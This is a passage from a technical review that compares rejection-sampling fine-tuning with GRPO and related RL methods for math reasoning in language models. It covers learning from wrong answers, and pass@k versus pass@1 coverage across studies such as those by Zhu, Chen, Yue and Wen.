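GRPO led by 0.2 to 4.0 points in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and by 8.4 to 10.9 points in Chaudhry's. The actual difference between the studies is larger, because Xiong and colleagues measured sampled responses and Chaudhry's main results use greedy decoding. With sampled responses, GRPO led by 16.6 to 25.1 points on Chaudhry's puzzles.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
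|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 860,000, mathematics | 73 or 100, integer puzzles |
| Filtered samples come from | Current model, every iteration | Base model, once (three rounds in one variant) |
| Clipping in filtered training | In RAFT++ only | None |
| Samples per problem | 4 each time | 192 in total |
| Gap in sampled accuracy | 2.5–4.0 (RAFT), 0.2–0.8 (RAFT++) | 16.6–25.1 |

The best-supported explanation for the gap is how often the samples are refreshed, though Chaudhry tested it only in part. Three rounds of sampling recovered about 30% of the gap, and nobody has tried rejection sampling on these puzzles with new samples at every step, as in GRPO. Other experiments also support it. When correct-only training used samples from the current model, it trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on GSM8K in Samineni and colleagues' experiments, and by 1.2 and 4.0 points on Carrino and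 colleagues' two larger models. But these experiments also used different tasks and models from Chaudhry's, and the 17.9-point deficit on Countdown shows that new samples do not guarantee a small gap.

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, clipping and the importance ratio together recovered 3.8 of the 4.0 points on the Qwen model and 1.7 of the 2.5 on the LLaMA model. The same correction would be hard to apply to samples drawn once from the base model, because each token would stop contributing after its probability had risen by 20%, and training would soon halt. Clipping can only help if the model keeps drawing new samples, so adding it alone would not fix the kind of training that Chaudhry tested.

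Neither the task nor the number of problems has been tested as an explanation. With 860,000 problems, a model sees few of them more than once or twice, and success on easy ones can prepare it for others. With 100 puzzles, filtered fine-tuning trained on the same solutions four or eight times, while GRPO revisited each puzzle about 24 times, generating new attempts each time. A direct test would run RAFT++ on the puzzles, or single-round filtering on the large mathematics set. GRPO's use of wrong responses and its higher learning rate may also explain part of the gap on the puzzles, but Chaudhry's experiment does not separate their effects.

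### What each method costs

When both methods sample from the current model, they use about the same amount of compute. Xiong and colleagues generated 4,096 responses per iteration for both RAFT and GRPO. RAFT then trains only on the correct ones, which saves some compute, especially early in training, when few are correct. Samineni and colleagues estimate that their version, which also trains on wrong responses, uses roughly as much compute as GRPO. PPO uses more than RAFT or GRPO because it has a second network.

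Drawing all the samples at the start can be cheaper, because the model generates them in one go and developers can reuse them for many training runs. Chaudhry recorded the time on an H100 processor for each method and puzzle set, with all three seeds together:

| Training puzzles | Filtered, final runs | Filtered, with tuning and evaluation | GRPO, training | GRPO, with evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
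| Easy | 21.3 hours | 53.1 hours | 15.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| Mixed | 7.0 hours | 31.0 hours | 27.1 hours | 32.0 hours |
| Curated | 5.9 hours | 26.3 hours | 25.1 hours | 29.4 hours |

On the mixed and curated sets, GRPO took about four times as long as the final filtered fine-tuning runs. The comparison somewhat favors filtered fine-tuning, because GRPO's hours include sampling, while the hours for filtered fine-tuning leave out the time spent generating the shared base-model samples. On the easy set, filtered fine-tuning was slower because it made eight passes over almost 14,000 correct solutions. On the other two sets, the tuning runs took up most of the time saved, although a developer who already had good settings would not need those runs.

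## What does a model learn from its wrong answers?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards wrong solutions, whereas GRPO lowers their probability. A wrong solution shows the model only what not to write, so its usefulness for training depends on which other responses gain the probability it loses.

### Where the probability goes

A language model gives each option a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Suppose a model chooses among four complete responses, of which A and B are correct. A gradient step of size 1 that raises log π_A adds 1 − π_A to the logit of A and subtracts π_v from the logit of each other response v. A step that lowers a response's log-probability reverses the signs. Each column below shows the result of one step from the same starting point.

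| Response | Start | Raise A | Lower C | Lower D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.300 | 0.555 | 0.436 | 0.293 |
| B (correct) | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| C (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.279 | 0.326 | 0.597 |
| D (wrong) | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| Pass rate | 0.400 | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.373 |

Raising the probability of A lowers that of every other response, including B, which is also correct. Lowering the probability of C raises that of the other three. A receives 78% of the freed probability, more than its proportional share of 60%, because the step raises each of their logits in proportion to the response's current probability. D gains as much as B, although D is wrong. Whether a penalty leads to better answers therefore depends on which of the remaining responses the model already favors.

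The last column shows how this can fail. D has little probability to lose, and the step mainly raises the probability of C, the most likely response. The pass rate falls, even though the model has become less likely to give the wrong answer D.

In on-policy training, the model samples C five times as often as D, so the penalties on C outweigh those on D. Averaged over the model's own samples, penalising wrong responses changes the four logits in proportion to +0.18, +0.06, −0.20 and −0.04. Rewarding correct responses gives exactly the same average, as Davis and Recht's identities imply. The contrast between single steps therefore can't fully explain why the two kinds of training produce different models.

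Chance and reused samples explain the rest. When the model always solves a problem, there are no wrong responses left to penalise, but rewards continue, and chance can then make the model collapse onto one correct response. Dang and colleagues proved this for a simple case.

### Training on only one kind of answer

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects by experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight new responses per problem in each batch. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from wrong ones. The correct-only version used importance ratios and clipping, so it was nearly the same method as RAFT++. A third version, W-REINFORCE, learned from both kinds, with a weight of 0.1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones.

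| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The wrong-only model never received a reward for a correct solution, yet its pass@1 on MATH came within a point of GRPO's. It also kept the base model's pass@256. The correct-only model gained nearly as much at pass@1 but fell below the base model on MATH with as few as four attempts. The AIME differences at pass@256 are only a few of 30 problems, but the pattern is the same on MATH, which is a much larger test.

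Entropy followed the same pattern. It stayed close to the base model's level in wrong-only training, fell quickly in correct-only training, and fell more gradually with GRPO. The correct-only model also solved problems on all eight attempts more often. This fits the idea that rewards cause most of their harm on problems the model has already mastered.

Zhu and colleagues give another reason that penalties do limited harm. The push on a sampled token is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. A wrong solution contains many ordinary words and symbols that the model is almost sure of, and a token with probability 0.99 gets only a fiftieth of the push on a token with probability 0.5. An entropy bonus lacks this protection because it lowers the probability of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, whether or not they make sense.

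They also trained Qwen3-4B, which can write a long chain of thought before its answer ("thinking mode") or answer without one. With thinking mode off, correct-only training did not improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH. Wrong-only training raised MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the original model reached with thinking mode on. The result shows that penalties can bring out a skill the model already has, but not that they can create one.

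Performance declined noticeably when wrong-only training continued for hundreds of steps, but it did not decline this way with W-REINFORCE. The experiments covered only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before any such training. A weaker model would have fewer good alternatives to receive the probability taken from wrong answers. GRPO also used a small KL penalty that was absent when training on only correct or only wrong answers, so the comparison with GRPO is not perfectly controlled.

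### Finding the step that went wrong

A penalty on a whole response also lowers its correct steps. Earlier work tried to avoid this by locating the mistake. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, first fine-tuned 7B models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then used wrong solutions from the fine-tuned model as follows:

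1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. Cut each solution off after every step in turn, and sample new endings from that point.
3. Estimate the chance that at least one of five new endings reaches the right answer.
4. Find the first step at which this chance is lowest.
5. Train with DPO to prefer a correct solution to the wrong one cut off at that step.

If a single ending succeeds 60% of the time before a step and 10% after it, the chance of at least one success in five tries drops from 99% to 41%. Harmless steps earlier in the solution cause no such drop, so it singles out that step. A step's advantage is the difference between the chance of success before and after it, so this is a form of reinforcement learning that assigns credit to individual steps.

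Setlur and colleagues found that this method improved accuracy as much as an eightfold increase in the original training data. Training on the model's own correct solutions matched a twofold increase. The gains in accuracy are smaller than these multiples suggest, because error falls slowly as data grows. In their fitted curves, error falls roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the amount of data. Eight times the data would remove about 27% of errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Twice the data would remove about 10% and 3%, respectively.

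The gain also depends on sampling many new endings and checking each one, which adds information that the original right-or-wrong marks did not contain. When Setlur and colleagues instead paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, DPO did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the eightfold figure is weak evidence about GRPO's lead over filtering.

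They also trained a model on solutions that reached the correct answer despite containing inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers. This model did worse than the one that had generated the solutions, and often produced more such steps. Bansal and colleagues had found that flaws did not transfer to the trained model when the data was moderately flawed, so the amount or kind of flaw probably matters.

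### Why penalties can destabilise training

Training on a correct response can raise its log-probability only to 0, where its probability is 1, but training against a wrong response can lower its log-probability without limit as its probability approaches zero. Halving the wrong response's probability always improves the objective by log 2, or about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a billion to one in two billion.

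The penalty also stays strong as the response becomes less likely. The gradient lowers the response's logit at a rate of 1 − π, which approaches its maximum as the response's probability π approaches zero. This rarely matters in on-policy training, because a model almost never samples a response with a probability of one in a billion. But a fixed dataset still contains that response, and training penalises it at nearly full strength every time it comes up. As lowering D showed, penalising an unlikely response mostly raises the probability of responses that are already likely, and may make other correct responses rarer.

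*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* demonstrates the problem with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. The base model generated 16 solutions per problem, and training made one pass over them with rewards of 1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the base model. By the end, most of its output lacked even the phrase that marks the final answer. PPO avoided collapse but made little progress, because clipping soon removed most of the samples from training.

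#### Tapered weights

The remedy, TOPR, gives correct responses a weight of 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and wrong responses a weight of −min(u, 1), where u is the importance ratio. If a wrong response's probability falls to a tenth of its original value, the penalty also falls to a tenth. Eliminating a wrong response can then improve the objective by only a fixed amount, so the objective has an upper bound. GRPO's clipping would remove the penalty entirely once the probability had fallen by 20%.

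TOPR remained stable and clearly outperformed training on the correct samples alone. Most of the improvement came from problems the model had rarely or never solved before. Both methods used the same old samples, so wrong answers can evidently help even when the model does not generate new samples.

Accuracy was highest when correct responses carried about 10% to 20% of the total absolute weight, whether they made up a tenth or half of the dataset. For a dataset that is half correct, weights of 0.3 on correct responses and −1.7 on wrong ones give correct responses a 15% share. W-REINFORCE's weights of 0.1 and −1 also give them a share of about 15% when 63% of responses are correct, as on MATH before training. This agreement is more persuasive because the two groups of researchers used different models and sampling schemes.

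A related sampling rule keeps only the first correct solution among 64 and fills the rest of the training set with wrong ones. It reached 79.6% on GSM8K over several rounds, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce and each was valuable.

#### Wrong answers in a supervised loss

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reach a similar result without starting from reinforcement learning. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) uses the fact that the old model is a mixture of two distributions:

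π_old = p · π₊ + (1 − p) · π₋.

Here π₊ is the success-conditioned distribution and π₋ is its counterpart for wrong responses. The model in training, π_θ, is trained to approximate π₊, so substituting π_θ for π₊ gives (π_old − p · π_θ) / (1 − p) as an estimate of π₋. NFT maximizes the likelihood of correct responses under π_θ and of wrong responses under this implied distribution. Training on wrong responses needs no extra network, because the implied distribution depends only on π_θ and the stored probabilities. Raising the probability of a wrong response under the implied distribution lowers its probability under π_θ.

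With u = π_θ / π_old, the loss on a wrong response is

−log[ (1 − p · u) / (1 − p) ].

This loss has a lower limit. For p = 0.25, it starts at 0, when u = 1, and falls only to −0.29 when the response's probability reaches zero. But it becomes infinite if u rises to 4, so Chen and colleagues cap the penalty. They found that harsher penalties on wrong responses that became more likely made the model worse. In practice, they apply the ratio to each token rather than to the whole response.

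At u = 1, the slope of the loss is −1 for a correct response and p/(1 − p) for a wrong one. Multiplying both by √((1−p)/p), which gives harder problems more weight, yields exactly GRPO's advantages, with the signs reversed because a loss is minimized. The two methods therefore make the same update when the samples are fully on-policy. Once the samples are no longer fully on-policy, GRPO cuts off updates at its clipping limits, while NFT reduces them gradually.

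The experiments used about 17,000 competition problems and new samples in every iteration. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO, and "correct only" means rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Correct only | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
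| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Learning from correct responses alone produced 83% of NFT's gain on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. Wrong responses accounted for the rest, and the gap between NFT and training on correct responses alone widened faster during training on the 32B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already imitate well, so learning from their mistakes matters more. Two models from different families of training data are too few to establish a trend with size, but the 32B result shows that wrong answers can help a larger model too.

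### Training a judge instead

Wrong solutions can also help train a second model to judge answers. In *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the generator trains only on correct solutions, as in other forms of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The second model trains by DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. At test time, it ranks the generator's solutions and picks the top one.

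Hosseini and colleagues call the second model a verifier, but it is a learned scorer, like a reward model. They ran three rounds, with 16 solutions per problem in each. Every round improved the generator, which made its mistakes harder to spot and gave the scorer better training data. The penalties affect only the scorer, so they cannot destabilise the generator.

On LLaMA 2 and Code Llama models, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and scoring methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Part of its lead over self-training comes from extra computing at test time, because V-STaR chose among 64 solutions while the scores for STaR and Yuan et al.'s RFT measured single attempts. V-STaR makes good use of the discarded data, but it doesn't make the generator more likely to succeed on a single attempt. GRPO does improve single attempts, so V-STaR's results can't show how much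 of GRPO's advantage comes from wrong answers.

### Unequal weights

W-REINFORCE fixes the weights of correct and wrong responses in advance. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, let them vary with the pass rate, as GRPO does, but keep the penalties stronger. With rewards of 1 and −1, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / √(σ² + δ²), minus a further 1 if the response is wrong.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the constant δ prevents very large weights when nearly all responses have the same reward. The next table compares the weights for groups of eight responses, with δ = 1 for illustration. Each pair gives the weight on a correct response, then on a wrong one.

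| Method | None correct | Two correct | Six correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0 | +1 / 0 | +1 / 0 | +1 |
| GRPO | 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 |
| W-REINFORCE | −1 | +0.10 / −1 | +0.10 / −1 | +0.10 |
| AGPO | −1 | +1.13 / −1.38 | +0.38 / −2.13 | 0 |

AGPO gives rare successes a large reward and ignores problems the model always solves. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 77.2% at pass@1 on MATH, a modest lead over W-REINFORCE at 76.3% and GRPO at 76.2%. At pass@256, AGPO and W-REINFORCE both scored 96.6%, compared with 94.7% for GRPO and 96.7% for the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, AGPO came closest to the base model at pass@256 but did not match it. The evidence for AGPO so far comes from its developers, some of whom work at JD.com.

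The REINFORCE baseline, which used equal weights of 1 and −1, scored 74.1% on MATH at pass@1 and 92.3% at pass@256, and its entropy fell nearly to zero. Those scores are almost the same as those of Zhu and colleagues' correct-only model, so including wrong answers was not enough to preserve variety. Once a model solves most training problems, correct responses far outnumber wrong ones, and equal weights let them dominate training. The benefit seems to depend on reducing the weight of correct responses as well as penalizing wrong ones.

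AGPO and W-REINFORCE also penalise groups with no correct response, although Xiong and colleagues got their largest gain over REINFORCE by removing such groups. The difference may come from the models or the strength of the rewards, but neither set of experiments isolates the cause.

### How much of the gap do wrong answers explain?

When filtering and reinforcement learning both keep drawing new samples, wrong answers can explain nearly all of the gap between them, but the gap is small. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO scored 1.2 points higher than filtering, and adding wrong answers through NFT more than closed that gap. On the 32B model, NFT recovered 6.4 of the 7.1 points between filtering and DAPO. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO beat correct-only training by 2.2 points at pass@1 on MATH but trailed it by 1.3 on AIME 2025. At pass@256 on MATH, GRPO's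 lead grew to 4.3 points.

Correct and wrong answers are equivalent on average when the samples are fresh, so these results don't mean that wrong answers contain information that correct ones lack. Wrong answers can make the update less noisy, as the control variate in MaxRL does, and they let developers rely less on rewards that narrow the model's range of solutions.

The larger gap that Chaudhry measured is harder to attribute to one cause, because his filtered training both discarded wrong answers and relied on old samples. The TOPR results suggest that training on wrong answers could close some of the gap even without new samples, but those results come from a different model and task, and Chaudhry did not train on the wrong solutions he had collected.

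## Does reinforcement learning mainly turn pass@k into pass@1?

Policy-gradient training against a verifier (RLVR) usually raises pass@1. It may do this by teaching a model to solve new problems, or by making it solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve given many attempts. In the second case, training mostly converts pass@k into pass@1, and the model can become unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

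Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Training raises the pass rate on one of them to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. The average scores are then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The pass@k curves cross between six and seven attempts. The trained model is far better for a user who tries once, but worse for one who can make 64 attempts and check them with a verifier.

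People often conflate three claims in this dispute: that RLVR raises pass@1, that it lowers coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once in a large number of attempts), and that it cannot teach a model to solve anything new. The third claim is the strongest, and it does not follow from the second, because a model that loses 40 problems and gains 10 also has lower coverage. Coverage also depends on the number of attempts. If training had left the second problem with a pass rate of 0.01 instead of zero, the trained model's pass@64 would be 0.74, well below the base model's, but its pass@1,024 would be almost 1.

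### From one model to many

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues used GSM8K and MATH to compare their instruction-tuned model with a version trained further by GRPO. The further training improved the accuracy of majority voting, which takes the most common answer among k samples, but did not improve pass@k.

Those two results are consistent if training mainly makes correct answers more common relative to wrong ones. Suppose the right answer to a problem makes up 30% of a model's samples and the most common wrong answer makes up 40%, so majority voting fails. If training changes the shares to 50% and 25%, voting succeeds, but pass@16 hardly changes because it was already above 99%.

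Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in many more models. For mathematics, they compared the Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B base models and LLaMA 3.1 8B each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They tested the models on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6.

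The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions, the 32B base model led by about nine points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, known for their strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind at large k.

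The curves also crossed in programming and visual mathematics, although those starting models had already been instruction-tuned. The programming results matter most because a program seldom passes a full set of unit tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also compared the 7B model's pass rates on Minerva before and after training. After training, more problems had a pass rate near 1 and fewer had a rate of 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of exactly zero. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved.

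#### Were the solutions already there?

A trained model might solve the same problems as its base model by new methods. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | earlier text) ), summed over the T tokens.

Researchers took two AIME problems and sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. They then measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses, where a perplexity of 1 would mean the base model was certain of every token. The perplexity was low, similar to that of the base model's own most typical responses. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's range.

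Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity can hide a single unlikely step because it averages over tokens. A 1,000-token solution in which each token has a probability of 0.9 under the base model has a perplexity of 1.11. If one decisive token instead has a probability of one in a million, perplexity rises only to 1.13, yet the base model would take that step once in a million tries. The test can show that a trained model writes much like the base model, but it could easily miss a single new idea.

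The researchers also checked solutions by hand to see whether the base model was guessing. Among GSM8K problems with a pass rate above zero but below 5%, the base model answered 25 correctly, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. The trained model also answered 25, 23 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. On AIME 2024, only six such problems had a clear verdict for the base model, and five of these had a sound solution. For the trained model, four out of six did.

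#### Other algorithms, other settings

To test whether the loss of coverage is specific to GRPO, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six policy-gradient methods, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. They compared each model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256, which they treated as a rough ceiling for what better sampling could achieve. On 821 test problems, the gap ranged from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, so the choice of method made little difference. With every method, most of the apparent room for improvement remained. The ceiling is probably too high, though, because it includes problems that the base model solved by a lucky guess.

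Longer training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. So did raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, but the base model still did better. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the drop in pass@256.

#### The contrast with distillation

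One model in the comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did expand the range of problems it could solve. It was trained on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning, so imitation does not in itself confine a model to problems it can already solve. That depends on who wrote the solutions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a model's own output has the same limitation as RLVR, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments it also raised pass@1 while lowering pass@32 on MATH. The single distilled model is a strong example, but its training differed from the RLVR model's in both amount and type.

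### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Since an AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. A language model's guesses are better than random, so some of a base model's coverage at large k may involve no successful reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If 10 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only one of those also has a correct chain of thought, pass@100 is 0.64 and CoT-Pass@100 is 0.10.

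They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had tested. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each chain of thought several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

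This is a serious objection to using pass@k on AIME to measure reasoning, but it does not refute the original result. On MATH500 and AMC23, the stricter measure showed little difference between the models, since the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the nine-point deficit, the trained model did not improve on the base model even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training problems, which all had whole-number answers, did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers. Guessing also can't explain why coverage fell in programming.

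The judge is another weak point. Wen and colleagues required a chain of thought to be complete as well as accurate, so a judge could reject a base model's terse solution even if its idea was right. A reasoning model acting as judge might also be more lenient towards long solutions in its own style. Manual checks on some of the hardest problems matched the judge's verdicts, but in Rao and colleagues' experiment on accepted solutions, language-model judges missed at least half of the flaws that people found.

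#### Why a coarse reward can favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues prove that training with a reward that depends only on the final answer still improves the reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning.

Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound. Sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, so the model is right 26% of the time. In a large group, GRPO gives sound chains an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training shifts probability towards sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

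The argument applies to rejection-sampling fine-tuning as well as GRPO, because keeping only the same model's correct answers raises the share of sound solutions from 20% to 69%. The proof covers only training problems that the model sometimes solves, not those it never solves.

In their own DAPO run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps, and within 20 steps it had also risen on new AIME problems. But progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered almost all of the easier training problems correctly, yet a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

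### How training loses problems it could solve

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that coverage falls because most RLVR training goes to problems where there is nothing left to gain, rather than because RLVR has reached the limit of what the model can do.

Raising a problem's pass rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, the multiplier is 256 at p = 0 and less than a trillionth at p = 1/8. So if one of a model's eight samples is correct, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 1. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256, and it may narrow the model's output in ways that hurt its performance on other problems.

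Over 20 epochs of training on the MATH training set, the share of training problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in at least seven of eight samples rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about 72%. Over the last 15 epochs, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

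#### Gains that the average hides

Suqin Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems as well as averages. Given 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three held-out benchmarks, the base model solved 711 and failed 265. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 that the base model had solved. Its average was therefore 11.7 points lower than the base model's, even though it could apparently solve some problems that the base model couldn't.

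It is hard to tell how many of those gains are real. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 256 on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, so it would appear to gain and lose such problems between two tests even if nothing had changed. One correct sample in the second test after none in the first is therefore weak evidence of a real gain. Five after none are stronger evidence, because if the pass rate has not changed and the two tests together produce five correct samples, all five will fall in the second test only about 3% of the time.

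Only three of the 38 gains at the end of training had five or more correct samples, while 32 of the 152 losses had at least five correct samples from the base model. The evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gained any. Suqin Yuan and colleagues take the recurrence of some apparent gains at successive checkpoints as further support for the gains, but problems that the base model had narrowly missed would also tend to recur.

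#### Training only on failures

A second experiment varied which problems contributed to the updates. One version used only problems with no correct samples out of eight, and others used only problems with one, four or eight correct samples. The experiment used W-REINFORCE because, unlike GRPO, it still learns from problems with no correct samples.

Training on problems where every sampled answer was wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct samples lowered pass@256, and the drop tended to grow with the number of correct samples. This is good evidence that the usual fall in pass@k at large k comes from training on problems the model can already solve.

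It is weaker evidence that the model learned something new. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 produces eight wrong answers 66% of the time, so the all-wrong groups include many problems that the model can easily solve in 256 attempts. Pushing the model away from its usual mistakes could raise coverage by making rare existing solutions more likely.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues used this analysis to develop Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much its coverage could still improve. It gives no weight to problems with four or more correct samples out of eight and about two-thirds of the total weight to problems with none. The next table compares BBG with W-REINFORCE, which they also tested with early stopping.

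| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-REINFORCE, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-REINFORCE, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

BBG kept the base model's coverage and most of the pass@1 gain. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 by ten points, but that is only three of the 30 problems. Each method had a single training run, and all used the same 7B model.

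#### Problems on the edge

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates the loss more narrowly, in problems that the base model rarely solves but can still solve with repeated sampling. He defines these "boundary" problems as those with a pass rate below 10% and a pass@256 above 40%, which implies a pass rate of at least about 0.2%. A group of eight samples often contains no correct answer to such a problem. GRPO then gets no training signal from the problem, while updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters needed to solve it. The correct solution may become even rarer before GRPO samples and reinforces it.

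In three GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B on an olympiad-level benchmark, average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. On MATH500, pass@256 rose slightly. Zhou reports that in a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points among the boundary problems, which would mean there was a large loss despite a nearly flat average. The size of that loss is uncertain because he counts 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall.

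His remedy keeps the model close to the base model on problems where all eight base-model samples are wrong, and applies GRPO to the rest. Across the three runs, it reached 29.0% at pass@1 and 73.0% at pass@256, better than both GRPO and the base model.

Zhou therefore shields the problems that Suqin Yuan and colleagues single out for training, yet both approaches preserved coverage. Both give special treatment to problems with no observed success instead of letting them drift with the rest. Stopping GRPO early also helped in a single run of Zhou's. Pass@1 was the same after 300 steps as after 1,000, and pass@256 was almost two points higher at 300.

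Reinforcement learning does not have to reduce coverage, although the usual recipe often does. MaxRL stayed above the base model at large k in most of Tajwar and colleagues' comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues' training on only incorrect responses kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Chaudhry's GRPO models lost so little at pass@64 that the drop could be due to chance.

### Can training reach new problems?

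GRPO gets no signal from a problem that it never solves, so the model can learn to solve that problem only by learning from other problems or with outside help.

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual on a varied mixture of tasks. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty would not hold back progress. They report higher pass@k than the starting model's on many tasks, including some that the starting model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues note that the same work also found reduced coverage on some tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier studies, which trained on one subject and for fewer updates, stopped before the model had explored much.

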